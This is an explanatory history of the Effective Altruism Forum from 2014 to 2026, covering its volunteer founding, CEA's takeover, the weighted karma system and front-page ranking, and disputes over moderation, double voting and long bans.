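# The Effective Altruism Forum: history, karma and moderation, 2014 to 2026

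## The volunteer-run forum and its handover to CEA, 2014 to 2017

The Effective Altruism Forum is a public discussion website for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Volunteers opened the site in September 2014, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run it since July 2017. CEA is a charity that began in 2011 as the umbrella body for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. The people involved chose the charity's name by vote on 5 December 2011, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, and did not plan for "effective altruism" to become the name of a movement.

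The Forum took its software and many of its habits, including karma, from LessWrong, an older discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The net score is the item's karma, and each user also has a running total from the votes on what they write. From the first day, users needed enough karma to publish on the Forum without asking permission.

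### Where the discussion took place before

Effective altruists talked online for years before they had their own site. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) describes the movement as forming from at least four overlapping groups that merged between 2008 and 2012. Two of these were LessWrong's readers and Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they cause. Felicifia began as Seth Baum's blog in 2006, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper launched a public forum under the same name in 2008. When Anthis, then in high school, asked there in January 2010 which careers would do the most good, other users sketched three paths that effective altruists still roughly use to sort careers: earning money to give away, working directly on a problem, and building the movement.

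By 2012 most of Felicifia's users had moved to social media. Carey stepped down as administrator that October, after four years, in a thread titled *Drawing my administrative role at Felicifia to a close*. A Facebook group called "Effective Altruists" opened the next month and became the main venue. It was busy, but Anthis reports that much of the social media and email discussion from those years is now lost.

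There was also a group blog at effective-altruism.com, open only to invited writers. According to Rice, the address was registered in April 2013 and the blog launched around June. The EA Forum's wiki entry dates the blog to 2012, so either the blog started at another address or the entry is a year off. The blog was nearly dormant, averaging 0.1 posts a week according to Carey's *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum* (2014).

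In the same article, Carey argued for a new site because discussion had become fragmented. Newcomers could not easily catch up on an issue, and writers had little reason to put care into comments that would soon disappear from view. Facebook at the time showed comments in a single list, so separate conversations under the same post became mixed together. LessWrong had solved both problems with nested replies and a searchable archive, but it covered a different subject.

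### Carey's plan and LessWrong's old code

Carey, by then a doctor about to study bioinformatics in London, set out the plan in *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014), posted on LessWrong shortly before the launch. The stated purpose was to improve "the quality of effective altruist discussion and coordination". Most of the plan was to give effective altruists what LessWrong's users already had: archived and searchable posts, nested comments, karma, meetup notices, introductory reading and a sidebar that gathered new posts from outside blogs. Carey expected people to use the new site to propose projects and argue about how to choose between good causes, and to keep going to LessWrong for technical AI, decision theory and anthropics (reasoning about what one's own existence is evidence for).

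Unlike LessWrong, the new site had no wiki and did not divide posts into a "Main" section for polished work and a "Discussion" section for the rest. It would also have no institutional affiliation. Carey attached the words "at least initially" to all three points, so the announcement did not guarantee that the forum would remain independent.

Mihai Badic designed the site, and the software company Trike Apps built it in about a month, without charge. Trike Apps worked from LessWrong's existing code, which was adapted from Reddit's. In 2017 the LessWrong team abandoned that code, which it called "a difficult-to-maintain fork of reddit", and wrote a new system, ForumMagnum. CEA adopted ForumMagnum for the Forum in 2018.

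### The first month

The Forum went live on 10 September 2014. Anyone could comment and vote immediately, but publishing an article required 30 karma. Users with less could email a draft to Carey, who explained the rule in *Minor Updates* (2014) and promised to ease it after a few weeks. For the first month, Carey therefore acted much like an editor. According to one user in the site's first *Open thread*, the aim was to start with curated, general-interest material and then let everyone publish. Vipul Naik, a co-founder of the website Open Borders, was the first to pass the threshold, with six comments in three days.

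Carey labelled the voting buttons "I found this helpful" and "I didn't find this helpful" in response to a warning from Robby Bensinger, a LessWrong user. Bensinger had said that people tend to vote for what they agree with, regardless of how well it is argued, and that karma can therefore lead to groupthink. Readers could still find comments helpful because they agreed with them, and nobody seems to have measured whether the wording made a difference.

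Several early users wanted a second, lower tier for questions and half-formed ideas. They found it daunting to post a simple question next to a long essay, and the open threads were already hard to search. Carey refused, arguing that a new site needed a critical mass of readers in one place and recalling the Main/Discussion split as one of the most hated features of LessWrong. In the open thread, Carey offered a rule of thumb that a piece belonged on the front page if it was at least three of "fun to read", "substantial", "relevant" and "reasoned". With two, it should go in the open thread or on Facebook, and with one it was no good. Users kept raising the subject for at least another year. In 2015 one regular user said that the lack of categories made old posts hard to find and that they would probably use the site less as a result.

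After a month the Forum had 43 new posts, on top of roughly 100 that it had inherited. The old blog had published only a tenth of a post per week, so it cannot have produced all of the inherited posts. Carey had added essays from elsewhere, including well-known LessWrong pieces. Carey now cut the karma needed to publish from 30 to 10, and reported not having had to delete any comments. This suggests that the early users behaved well, but it is weak evidence of how the site would cope with worse ones. There were few users, most already knew each other's work, and Trike Apps had installed the moderation tool only the previous week.

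The threshold later fell to five. Newcomers asked for five upvotes in the open thread, and regulars vouched for people they knew from Facebook, so the threshold served more to introduce newcomers than to test quality.

### Moderators or votes

Before the site had any posts, LessWrong users argued in the comments on Carey's announcement about how to keep it good. One commenter hoped the moderators would follow "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism", an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on how online communities decay when nobody is willing to remove people. The same commenter wanted moderators to "squash" divisive conversations about race, gender and social justice, which the commenter thought had damaged neighbouring communities. The commenter also hoped for a balance of topics, so that the risks of advanced AI did not take up ten times as much room as public policy.

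Another user criticized the essay directly, saying it made claims about how communities behave but cited no studies and few concrete examples. This user attributed its high score on LessWrong largely to its author's charisma. The user also argued that its advice came from Usenet, the pre-web discussion network, where moderators could only censor a message or let it stand. A site with voting could instead let people post freely and make the good material easy to find, as large group blogs such as the *Huffington Post* did. The user added that a well-argued post on a divisive subject might attract readers whom a cautious site would never reach.

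The same user then acknowledged that what worked for a mass-market blog might fail on a site for serious discussion, and that some good contributors had already left LessWrong because poor comments spoiled their day. Such people are hard to count because they leave without voting. The user still thought LessWrong had been too heavy-handed, and raised the idea of switching off the downvote button for the first few months. Another commenter thought the bigger danger was that the site would recruit only from LessWrong. The front page was full of mathematics, the commenter said, and full-time charity workers would leave as soon as they saw it.

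Neither side had any data, and Bensinger's worry about groupthink counts against voting, since a filter based on agreement will hide good dissent along with bad writing. In practice, Carey's position was closer to that of the people who favored votes. Years later, in the thread *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense*, Carey recalled proposing only a short list of grounds for intervention in 2014 (spam, abuse, guilt-trips and destructive advocacy) and expecting "to be able to stay out of users' way".

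### An investigation on the site

The most heavily discussed post of the volunteer years was *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, a long dossier that five users, including Jeff Kaufman and Lewis, published in October 2016. It covered Intentional Insights, an organisation led by Gleb Tsipursky that wrote about effective giving for a general audience. The discussion had started on Kaufman's Facebook page, and the five users turned it into a numbered, searchable document with screenshots. This was the sort of lasting record that Carey had said Facebook could not provide.

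They reported that the organisation claimed "active collaborations" with EA groups with little basis. The director of Giving What We Can had written to Tsipursky in May 2016 asking him to stop claiming its support, but his promotional documents still included its name in mid-October. One of those documents implied that each of his articles for the charity The Life You Can Save brought in about 600 donors, while the charity estimated that all of them together had brought in two or three donations.

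Some of the conduct had taken place on the Forum. Paid contractors praised Tsipursky's posts there without mentioning that he employed them, and he thanked them as if they were strangers. He denied asking supporters for upvotes, but six hours later someone produced a screenshot showing that he had. Tsipursky later conceded that the denial had been "less than fully forthcoming". The episode was awkward for anyone who had hoped that votes would do the moderators' work, because votes sort good from bad only when they come from independent readers. People had to compare accounts by hand to notice that some of the praise was not independent.

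Kaufman and colleagues also listed the accusations they had come to think were mistaken or unfair, disclosed their own conflicts of interest and acknowledged evidence that the contractors did support the cause. The post drew 182 comments, apparently more than any earlier post.

### The handover of July 2017

By then the Forum was established but hardly growing. It had 314,789 page views in its first year and 345,832 in its second, a rise of about 10 per cent, according to Google Analytics. By comparison, the number of people visiting the 80,000 Hours site rose by 62 per cent in 2016. Trike Apps still hosted the Forum for free. Volunteers from Rethink Charity, a group that ran EA community projects, maintained it. They included Tom Ash, Peter Hurford and Patrick Brinich-Langlois. Rebecca Raible and Alison Woodman did much of the moderating.

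On 2 July 2017 Julia Wise of CEA announced in *Changes to the EA Forum* that the charity was taking over the forum. Wise (2017) explained that the volunteers had decided to pass on the main responsibility because the EA community had grown so much. Carey wrote in the comments, "I've moved toward research and CEA has grown", and said that managing a forum was therefore no longer a sensible use of Carey's time. Neither said much about the condition of the software, but JP Addison, the programmer who eventually took on the job, was more direct in *Reflections on seven years building*. The site Addison took on had 300 to 400 active users a month and worked badly on phones, and the hosting provider was threatening to switch it off unless someone upgraded it. According to Addison, Carey asked CEA to step in.

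Wise promised to keep the Forum largely as it was. She and Larissa Hesketh-Rowe replaced the outgoing moderators, and she asked for more moderators, preferably people who did not work for CEA. The only definite change was that the Forum would move from effective-altruism.com to forum.effectivealtruism.org, making it part of the site that CEA used to introduce the movement to the public.

A user named Josh objected two days later. He argued that the introductory site was meant to make effective altruism welcoming, whereas the Forum was detailed, sometimes controversial and not always friendly. Giving them the same name and a matching design would link them in search results and in people's minds. Either newcomers would arrive in large numbers and make the Forum as shallow as the Facebook group, or the Forum would stay as it was and put newcomers off the whole movement. Only one comment in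 the thread, Carey's farewell, scored higher than Josh's.

CEA answered after ten days and a reminder. It wanted fewer near-identical addresses and, eventually, a single login for its various sites. It cited the example of Y Combinator, the start-up investor, which keeps a polished front page on the same domain as Hacker News, a discussion board with a rougher tone. CEA thought readers could tell an organisation from the people who post on its site. The Forum was already the fourth Google result for "effective altruism", and CEA did not plan to add links to it from the introductory pages. This was a fair answer to the fear of a flood of newcomers. It was a weaker answer to the other half of the objection, since a reader put off by a frank thread may not stop to work out who wrote it. On that point, CEA replied that the association already existed and that only a change of name would remove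 it.

Someone else asked whether CEA, with its reputation now attached to the Forum, would start removing posts it considered unhelpful to the movement. Wise said that the existing rules would stand. Moderators screened posts in the Facebook group because it had more than 13,000 members and no downvotes. On the Forum, votes and the karma threshold filtered posts instead, and moderating took her less than an hour a week. She did not expect people to read everything on the site as CEA's opinion. Three months later, however, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update October 2017* (2017) named the risk that one individual might tarnish the movement's reputation, and listed "an active role in online moderation" among CEA's safeguards, without singling out the Forum.

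The move to the new address took fifteen months. The old address began redirecting in October 2018, to a site that ran on different software.

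## The 2018 relaunch and the weighted karma system

CEA had run the Forum for about a year when it had to replace the software. Trike Apps confirmed that it would stop hosting and maintaining the site at the end of 2018, and CEA's developers did not know the old code well enough to improve it. On 19 July 2018 CEA published a plan, *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* (2018), and asked users to comment.

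### Choosing LessWrong's code

CEA had weighed four options: customising an off-the-shelf discussion package, patching the existing code and moving it to another server, adapting the code that LessWrong had just written for its own relaunch, or writing something new. Trike Apps warned against patching because the old setup was brittle and would be hard to run elsewhere. Writing a new system would have meant repeating much of LessWrong's work, and CEA found no off-the-shelf package that suited it as well as LessWrong's code.

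LessWrong's old site had also faced end of life before ForumMagnum replaced it. According to *Forum Magnum*, LessWrong's introductory page for the code, the programmers started with Vulcan, an open-source framework for forums and news sites, and then made their own heavily altered copy of it. By July 2018, ForumMagnum had been running on a live site for nearly a year. The LessWrong team had already moved old posts and karma out of a system very like the Forum's, and it worked near CEA's developers in Berkeley.

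CEA acknowledged that the code was young, with few outside contributors and no large company supporting it. It therefore set up a formal support arrangement with LessWrong and decided to change as little as possible, so that people who knew the code would do most of the maintenance. This was sensible for a small team, but it also meant that the Forum adopted LessWrong's voting rules along with its software.

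CEA hoped to switch over in late August or early September, but the public launch came about two months late. *Welcome to the New Forum!* (Gertler, 2018) was posted at 00:06 UTC on 8 November, which was still the afternoon of 7 November in California. The EA Forum's wiki entry gives the earlier date. CEA's team said in the comments on LessWrong's notice, *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, that it was still adding two promised features, sequences (ordered sets of posts) and the section for posts about the movement. In the same comments, the lead developer described the Forum's code as a copy of LessWrong's "with fairly minimal changes".

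The 2018 plan went well beyond CEA's earlier promise to keep the Forum largely as it was. CEA wanted the site to become "the main hub for content and discussion in the community", with all of the movement's top researchers posting and commenting regularly. It said many of them had rough notes that would never become academic papers, but that they might publish these if they could count on credit and useful comments. CEA's first goal was to recruit these researchers. Newcomers would follow later, and CEA said it would not link to the Forum prominently until the standard of discussion was solid.

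### What a vote is worth

On the old site a vote counted the same whoever cast it. The new one gave readers two kinds of vote, an ordinary vote (one click) and a strong vote (click and hold), and tied the value of both to the voter's own karma. These are the main steps of the scale that CEA announced:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
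| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 16 |

The karma thresholds get much further apart towards the top. A user needs 90 more karma to raise a strong vote from 2 points to 3, and 250,000 more to raise it from 15 to 16. In July 2018 nobody on the Forum had got past the 8-point level, so the upper half of the scale was unused.

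The lower half still made a large difference. If seven people with new accounts each upvote a comment, they add 7 points, which one user with 2,500 karma can cancel with a single strong downvote. Strong votes would not help the newcomers, because a strong vote from an account with no karma is also worth 1 point. Once they have 10 karma each, four of them can outvote the established user by 8 points to 7 with strong upvotes.

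Nearly all of this scale still applies. In June 2025, the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page listed the same sixteen levels of strong vote, differing only in that ordinary votes stopped at 2 points, with no third level at 25,000 karma. CEA began moving the site to new code in June 2026, but Etherington (2026) called the home page "largely unchanged" in *EA Forum Update* and announced no new vote weights.

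### How the front page orders posts

The old Forum listed posts by date alone, so every new post pushed the others down. CEA was reluctant to allow many links to outside articles for this reason. The new front page used what CEA called a slightly modified version of the algorithm at Hacker News, which balances a post's votes against its age. The usual statement of the Hacker News formula is:

rank = (points − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

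A two-hour-old post with 10 points scores 9 ÷ 12.1, or 0.74. A day-old post with 100 points scores 99 ÷ 352, or 0.28, so it appears lower despite having ten times the points. If the user with 2,500 karma strongly downvotes the new post, it drops to 3 points and a score of 0.16, and the older post overtakes it. Early votes therefore matter a great deal, and a few people with heavy votes can decide whether a post gets further attention.

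The result depends on the exponent, which CEA's announcement did not give. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.8, the day-old post would lead from the start, by 1.98 to 1.71. A later comment on *Design changes and the community section* announced a Forum team trial with a third of users, in which people who visited less often saw a "slower" front page that gave more weight to karma and less to recency.

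### The case against weighted votes

CEA listed among the plan's risks that the karma system was more "elitist". In its defence, CEA argued that the movement should hold itself to unusually high standards of discussion, and that people who had contributed a lot could judge a post better than someone who had just opened an account. It did not want a "tyranny of a few users", but thought this was unlikely because the users with the most karma at the time held quite different views from one another.

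One commenter accepted that some weighting might be better than strict moderation, but asked what a maximum of sixteen times the voting power would achieve that two or four times would not. CEA's argument supports giving experienced users more say, but does little to justify any particular number.

A second commenter worried about copying LessWrong's karma system, writing that there was a "non-negligible chance" it was subtly harming that site's community, perhaps by changing what people felt motivated to write, as Facebook's likes can. The commenter thought that nobody on either team was likely to understand such effects well, and that any hidden fault in a shared system would affect both sites.

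Another user replied that any voting system has faults, and that the new one was unlikely to be worse than the old. The first user answered with a hypothetical case in which two sites' voting systems each discourage 10 per cent of good comments. If the systems differ, perhaps only 1 per cent of good comments will do badly under both, so most of what one site loses can survive on the other. If one site copies the other's system, both lose the same 10 per cent. This holds even if LessWrong's system is the best available, which the user thought it might well be. The user suggested making the Forum's karma different in some way, for instance by averaging votes instead of adding them up, or by hiding the scores.

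CEA replied that it had seen the shared code as a way to reduce risk, because it would be easier for a small team to maintain, but agreed that sharing it also meant any harm the code did could affect both sites. It said it would make as few changes as possible during the move and consider diverging from LessWrong later. The table of vote weights in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, is still the same as the Forum's.

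Four years later, *Revisiting the karma system* (Arepo, 2022) reported that its author had strong votes worth 5 points, and was close to 6, after fewer than a dozen posts. Arepo thought this gave them far too much power over beginners. Arepo argued that users with the most karma tend to be the most active and probably the most committed to the movement's existing views, so the site would lean towards those views even with equal votes, and weighted votes make it lean further. The effect should be greatest on comments, which get fewer votes. Arepo also expected scores to inflate as users' votes gained weight, though the growing readership makes this hard to separate from simple popularity.

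The argument resumed in April 2025, when *Poll* (Howard, 2025) asked users whether voting power should rise with karma. A user named Jason, whose own strong votes were worth 9 points, gave two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, nine people give a comment ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each, and three give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends at −6 although three-quarters of the voters approved of it. In the second, a comment receives five strong downvotes and four strong upvotes, each worth 6 points. It also ends at −6, which Jason recalled was low enough for the site to hide it, even though opinion is almost evenly split.

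Jason was less troubled by the scale than by users' freedom to cast strong votes at will. Someone with 100 karma who always votes strongly can have more influence than a veteran who rarely does. One proposed fix was to count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when the site decides whether to hide something. In the first example, only one downvote would then keep its full weight, and the comment would finish at +5. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* had proposed the blunter remedy of abolishing strong votes or halving their value.

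Toby Tremlett of the Forum team defended the system in Howard's thread, saying that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable and that karma correlates fairly well with good judgement about what belongs on the site. Tremlett usually agreed when users voted a post below zero, and did not often see strong downvotes burying good material. The user titotal replied that r/excel, a Reddit section about spreadsheets, was roughly three times as active as the Forum and relied entirely on volunteer moderators. Jason thought the comparison was incomplete because the Forum also has to cope with sudden scandals.

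Other users said they still saw controversial posts change people's minds. Abraham Rowe argued that the system had run long enough that any serious entrenchment would already be visible. But Bob Jacobs, who had largely stopped using the site, pointed out that people driven away by the karma system are not there to answer a poll about it. Jacobs also noted that votes on the Forum help decide who will have voting power later, which gives each faction a reason to upvote its friends and downvote its opponents. The Forum has rules against some of this conduct, but the incentive exists even if everyone follows them.

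Neither side had much evidence beyond personal experience. Jacobs's point especially weakens the defenders' evidence, since that evidence comes mostly from people whom the system suits. One participant suggested testing whether the highest-scoring posts match the opinions of the users with the most karma, but doubted that they would, because those users seemed to disagree about so much.

### Agreement votes

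Carey had relied on the wording of the voting buttons to keep agreement out of karma. In 2022, LessWrong tried a more direct solution, a second vote for agreement. *Two-factor voting* (Reinstein, 2022) asked for the same on the Forum that June, so that readers could value a contribution without endorsing its claims.

The Forum team turned on agreement voting for all new comment threads in September. A reader can now raise a comment's karma and also mark it as wrong. Agreement votes do not affect the author's karma or the order of comments. The team had planned to test the feature first by letting authors opt in, but the test went slowly, and the results on LessWrong persuaded the team to go ahead.

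One user immediately objected that the second vote was confusing, and could not imagine wanting more people to see a comment they strongly disagreed with. Another replied that the objection itself was a good example, because it argued sensibly and in good faith for a position the replier rejected. The objector was unconvinced and said that both votes would go the same way in the vast majority of cases. If many readers vote that way, karma still partly reflects agreement.

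The agreement count is also a poor measure of opinion, because it uses the same weights as karma. In the February 2023 thread *How can we improve discussions on the Forum?*, one user asked for agreement votes worth one point each, so that people could use comments as accurate polls. Agreement voting originally covered only comments, and several users wanted it for posts too.

### Posts about the movement itself

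Lizka and Ben (2023), of the Forum team, also criticised karma, arguing in *Karma overrates some topics* that it favours topics on which more readers can have an opinion. Specialists in global health, animal welfare and forecasting may not read each other's work, but they all belong to the effective altruism movement and can vote on posts about it. Most votes are upvotes, so more voters generally means more karma. The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all Community posts, although that category received less than a third of the year's karma.

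They gave the example of an author who writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a little appreciation, then quickly writes a complaint about the Forum's font and gets many votes. The author may start to believe that the community cares more about fonts. Ranking adds to this effect because a post with more karma stays on the front page longer and collects more votes there. This problem is different from the one Arepo and Jason described, and giving every vote equal weight would not fix it, because it comes from the number of people voting.

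Several readers disagreed. One said that high karma is useful because it marks posts that a general reader will enjoy, and that the real problem is that good specialist work gets low scores. Another worried that phrases like "lowest common denominator" could shut down debate, especially for newer users. A third asked what entitled the team to decide which posts mattered more.

The site had tried to separate Community posts before. The 2018 plan included a Community area, which had its own tab in 2019. After the Forum introduced topic tags in 2020, the team returned Community posts to the front page with a default handicap of 25 karma points. In 2022 a reader of Arepo's post counted thirteen posts on the front page, only about half of which were on topics other than the movement. Another reader suggested raising the handicap to 75 or 100.

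In February 2023 the team moved Community posts into a section further down the page that showed three at a time. It also removed comments on those posts from the site's recent discussion feed. *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) presented this as a test of about a month. Only moderators and their helpers could apply or remove the Community label, because the team expected writers to try to avoid it.

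The change was sensitive because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed three months earlier, and users were still arguing about what had gone wrong. One commenter said that if people were drawn to such discussions, the team ought to ask why, and that moving the discussions could leave people feeling silenced. Others were relieved, including one who described feeling "pretty liberated" and thought removing the comments from the feed had been the key step.

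Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues reported the results in March 2023 in *Design changes & the community section*. Engagement was 7 per cent lower than in the previous month across the whole Forum and 8 per cent lower on Community posts. The team also interviewed at least 20 people and surveyed 45, of whom 73 per cent rated the change 5 or more on a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The team kept the section but collapsed it by default, so visitors saw only its heading until they opened it.

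These figures show that Community discussion survived the change, but not what effect the section had. There was no control group, as one commenter pointed out, and interest in FTX was probably fading anyway. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, noticed a tension in the team's account. The team said that people liked the section because it kept them away from discussions they regretted joining, but also that Community posts had lost hardly any more attention than the rest of the site.

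Lizka returned to the question in July 2023 and thought that engagement with Community posts had probably fallen, though there was also less big news to discuss. Total time spent on the Forum had stopped growing, and she was not sure why. She also compared posts from the Forum's weekly email that she judged to be of roughly similar quality. Excluding the top few posts each week, Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80.

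## Moderation rules and disputed decisions, 2018 to 2026

Votes determine how prominently a post appears on the Forum, but moderators decide whether it can stay there. Carey had wanted them to act only against spam and a few other kinds of misconduct. After the 2018 relaunch, when CEA set out to raise the standard of discussion, moderators also tried to improve how people argued. This takes more judgement, because moderators are more likely to disagree about whether a comment is a sneer than about whether it is an advertisement.

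### The rules

The *Guide to norms on the Forum* sets three basic requirements: be kind, stay on topic and be honest. Users must at least be civil, which rules out sneering and snark, and should generally assume good faith. They must not mislead or manipulate, and should try to give their real reasons and say how uncertain they are. Moderators may delete hate speech, harassment, trolling, deliberate misinformation and clickbait titles, along with anything that advocates major harm or illegal activities or that readers could easily take that way. They apply these rules more strictly on sensitive subjects.

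One user found it jarring to read that someone had been banned for "violating a norm", because the word suggests an informal understanding among users. The user asked why the moderators did not call the norms rules. The Guide separates the norms that moderators enforce from optional advice, such as putting a summary at the top of a post. But the enforced norms are broad, and their meaning depends heavily on how moderators apply them.

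Users may write under a pseudonym and have more than one account. They may not impersonate anyone, reveal the real name of someone who prefers anonymity, or use two accounts to vote on the same item or express the same opinion twice. A ban applies to the person, so a banned user may not come back under another name. Moderators promise never to share a poster's IP address, but they reserve the right to explain a ban in public even if doing so threatens the user's anonymity.

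A separate policy covers personal information about other people. Moderators consider how sensitive it is, how much it matters to an important discussion, and how public it is elsewhere. They can remove the information or encode it with rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Readers can decode the text in seconds, but a search for the person's name will not find it.

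The team later said it would also reply to anonymous accusations posted without evidence, reminding readers that anyone could have written them. One user opposed any policy of suppressing rumours, arguing that many stories of bad conduct are impossible to verify and that more rumours would have helped with FTX and recent cases of sexual harassment. A reminder leaves the accusation visible, but it may still deter someone who has a true story and no documents to support it.

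### From first post to appeal

A new user's first post generally stays off the Frontpage until an administrator has checked it for spam and rule-breaking. One newcomer whose post had waited over a weekend emailed the team, calling them "dipshits", and the moderators banned the newcomer indefinitely.

Moderators also sort posts into Frontpage and Personal Blog. Posts for or against a political candidate go to Personal Blog. Neutral requests for opinions about a candidate also go there, because the replies tend to turn into advocacy, as do policy posts that have little to do with the movement's main causes. A post about a campaign to increase Canadian development aid, however, can stay on the Frontpage. Personal Blog posts still appear on the author's profile, on topic pages and in the full list of posts, and some authors choose the category themselves.

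It is sometimes hard to tell whether a post belongs in Personal Blog. One moderator pushed to move a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky there because they saw no connection with effective altruism. The moderator later admitted that this was wrong, because Yudkowsky mattered to far more users than they had realised.

A moderator can warn a user who breaks a rule without consulting anyone. Bans and other restrictions need a discussion with the rest of the team, according to the internal handbook that Addison and Lizka (2025) made public in *Some moderation team principles*. Under the handbook, moderators should also ask whether an unusual intervention would make sense as a general policy, and check whether they are reacting to criticism of something they like. The handbook warns that users who fear arbitrary bans will avoid useful behaviour such as criticising posts.

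JP Addison, a moderator and programmer for the site, compared the Guide to a legal code and the public history of decisions to case law. Addison thought the Forum was closer to this model than LessWrong, where moderators relied more on their own judgement of whether a user was contributing. On the Forum, one or two other moderators had to second any nontrivial decision. Addison acknowledged that this was far from a judicial standard, and thought moderators owed explanations to established users but mostly not to new ones.

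The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* shows how penalties build up. One user received a warning for repeated rudeness, then a three-month ban for another rude comment. Another received a six-month ban for flamebait and trolling. Will Aldred, the moderator who announced that ban, noted that the user had mostly argued against groupthink in the movement, and worried that the ban might make the Forum more of an echo chamber. Aldred went ahead, reasoning that most internet discussion spaces end up overrun by trolls if nobody intervenes.

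Moderators have gone straight to an indefinite ban for an extremely racist comment. They banned another user for a year because the user's posts seemed largely AI-generated, even though detection tools gave conflicting scores. The moderator who explained the decision was dissatisfied with the process but thought waiting for near-certainty would do too much harm as bots became more common.

A banned user, or anyone acting for them, can appeal through an online form. In one case, moderators rejected a post that asked whether murdering a meat-eater should be considered ethical, and banned its author for a month because they thought it could be read as promoting violence. Two established users appealed, arguing that the post was a legitimate hypothetical question and clearly not a call to action.

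Three members of the moderation team who had not taken part in the original decision reviewed it. All three thought the rule against advocating harm made sense. Two thought the post broke it but disagreed about whether it deserved a ban or a warning. The third thought the post was acceptable. The reviewers also considered the author's record, which included total karma of −38 after 8 posts and 30 comments, repeated attempts to publish similar material, and an apparently false answer about a second account. They replaced the ban with a warning and a three-week limit of one comment every three days and one post a week.

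The reviewers apologised for the original notice, which was rushed and left out most of the reasons. They said that they could not put this much work into most cases, and that they had done so here because respected users had made serious points. A newcomer without such supporters would probably have served the month. One critic was still unhappy that the rule covered material that readers might merely perceive as advocating harm, and that the team would not quote the post it had judged.

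According to the Guide, the moderation team is working on a process for someone outside the team to review every appeal. A user quoted this sentence in about 2024, and it is still in the current version. Two moderators and an adviser to the moderation team reviewed the meat-eater case.

### Double voting and second accounts

Moderators treat vote manipulation more severely than most rudeness, because authors and readers rely on karma to show what other people value. The Guide prohibits voting on the same item from two accounts and "mass voting" on someone's posts just because of who wrote them. It also discourages users from recruiting friends or colleagues to vote, especially against criticism of their own work.

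Votes are normally private, even from administrators. Moderators may inspect them if they have strong reason to suspect sockpuppets, mass downvoting or an attempt to get round a ban, or if there is a severe safety concern. A developer has to query the database for them, and usually gives them anonymised results first. If these look bad enough, a few moderators learn who the user is. One moderator estimated that the team did this no more than once or twice a month on average.

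The team keeps the exact triggers secret so that people cannot work around them. In a comment on the Guide, one user described receiving a warning after the moderation system alerted the team to how often they had voted on another user's comments. The user said they had read many of that person's comments to understand their thinking and had judged each one separately. Software therefore seems to check for suspicious voting patterns, although people rarely look at the votes themselves, and a careful reader can trigger an alert. The user would have preferred a public warning, as in the past, so that others could discuss whether it was fair.

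Past notices give a rough idea of the penalties:

| What moderators reported | Sanction |
|---|---|
| 12 double votes in one day, some for the user's own comments | 1 month |
| 13 double votes, most of them probably accidental, and a thread in which one person posed as two | 2 months |
| Four extra accounts voting on or reacting to the user's own post | 6 months |
| More than 200 double votes | 6 months |
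| Eight accounts voting in the dispute over Nonlinear | Indefinite |
| New accounts used to get round an earlier ban | 10 or 20 years |

In the first and fourth of these cases, some moderators had a conflict of interest with the user, so those who decided the case saw only anonymised records. One user had thought the normal starting penalty for deliberate double voting was six months, and asked why the first case had led to only one month.

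A bitter dispute began in September 2023, when former workers' allegations of mistreatment by Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, became public. In late 2023 or early 2024, moderators announced that one person had used eight accounts to downvote posts and comments from Nonlinear and upvote criticism of it. They banned all eight accounts indefinitely. Readers had been using the scores in those threads to judge how the community saw the allegations, so the extra votes could have misled them about community opinion as well as the quality of comments.

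Some users questioned whether the moderators should name people in such notices. One argued that the damage to someone's reputation could be a much heavier penalty than a one-month ban, and that a private warning would stop most people from double voting again. Others replied that users need to see decisions to judge whether the moderators are consistent, and that double voting would become more common if the first offence carried no penalty. Jason, the user who had analysed strong votes, suggested that permanently removing an offender's right to vote might fit the offence better than public disclosure. The moderators removed the name from one early notice while rethinking their policy, but left other names in place.

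### Émile P. Torres and a ten-year ban

Torres is a writer and a prominent critic of effective altruism. Around September 2022, moderators temporarily banned Torres and another user over a thread about who had written *Democratising Risk*, a paper criticising the study of threats to humanity's survival. The moderators said that the other user had posted something misleading, been slow to correct it and been uncivil in the comments. On 1 October they said they had "strong reason to believe" that Torres had used a second account to get round the ban. They extended Torres's ban by 20 years, to 1 October 2042, because they no longer trusted Torres to follow the rules.

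In December 2022 moderators banned another user for ten years for the same offence. This user had been banned three times before and was serving a fourth ban, of six months. The moderators were not certain that any particular new account belonged to the user, but were about 99 per cent sure that at least one did. The user then confirmed this, called the new accounts a protest, and pointed out that one of them had questioned the business of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The user also claimed that CEA was considering a ban from its conferences, which would make a Forum ban much more serious. Moderators later linked the user to yet another account and made the ban indefinite.

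One critic of these decisions argued that the moderators cared more about civility than about important arguments, and that they punished critics of the movement more harshly than insiders. The critic thought Torres's violation had probably been minor, and that the second user's behaviour had been steadily improving. A defender replied that moderation means nothing if people can ignore a ban, and doubted that insiders had gone unpunished for worse behaviour. Neither documented a comparison of how critics and insiders were treated. Some people who supported a severe penalty thought ten years was an odd length, and preferred an indefinite ban with a right to apply for reinstatement, which would have made it clearer what the user could do to come back.

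### CEA's moderators and criticism of CEA

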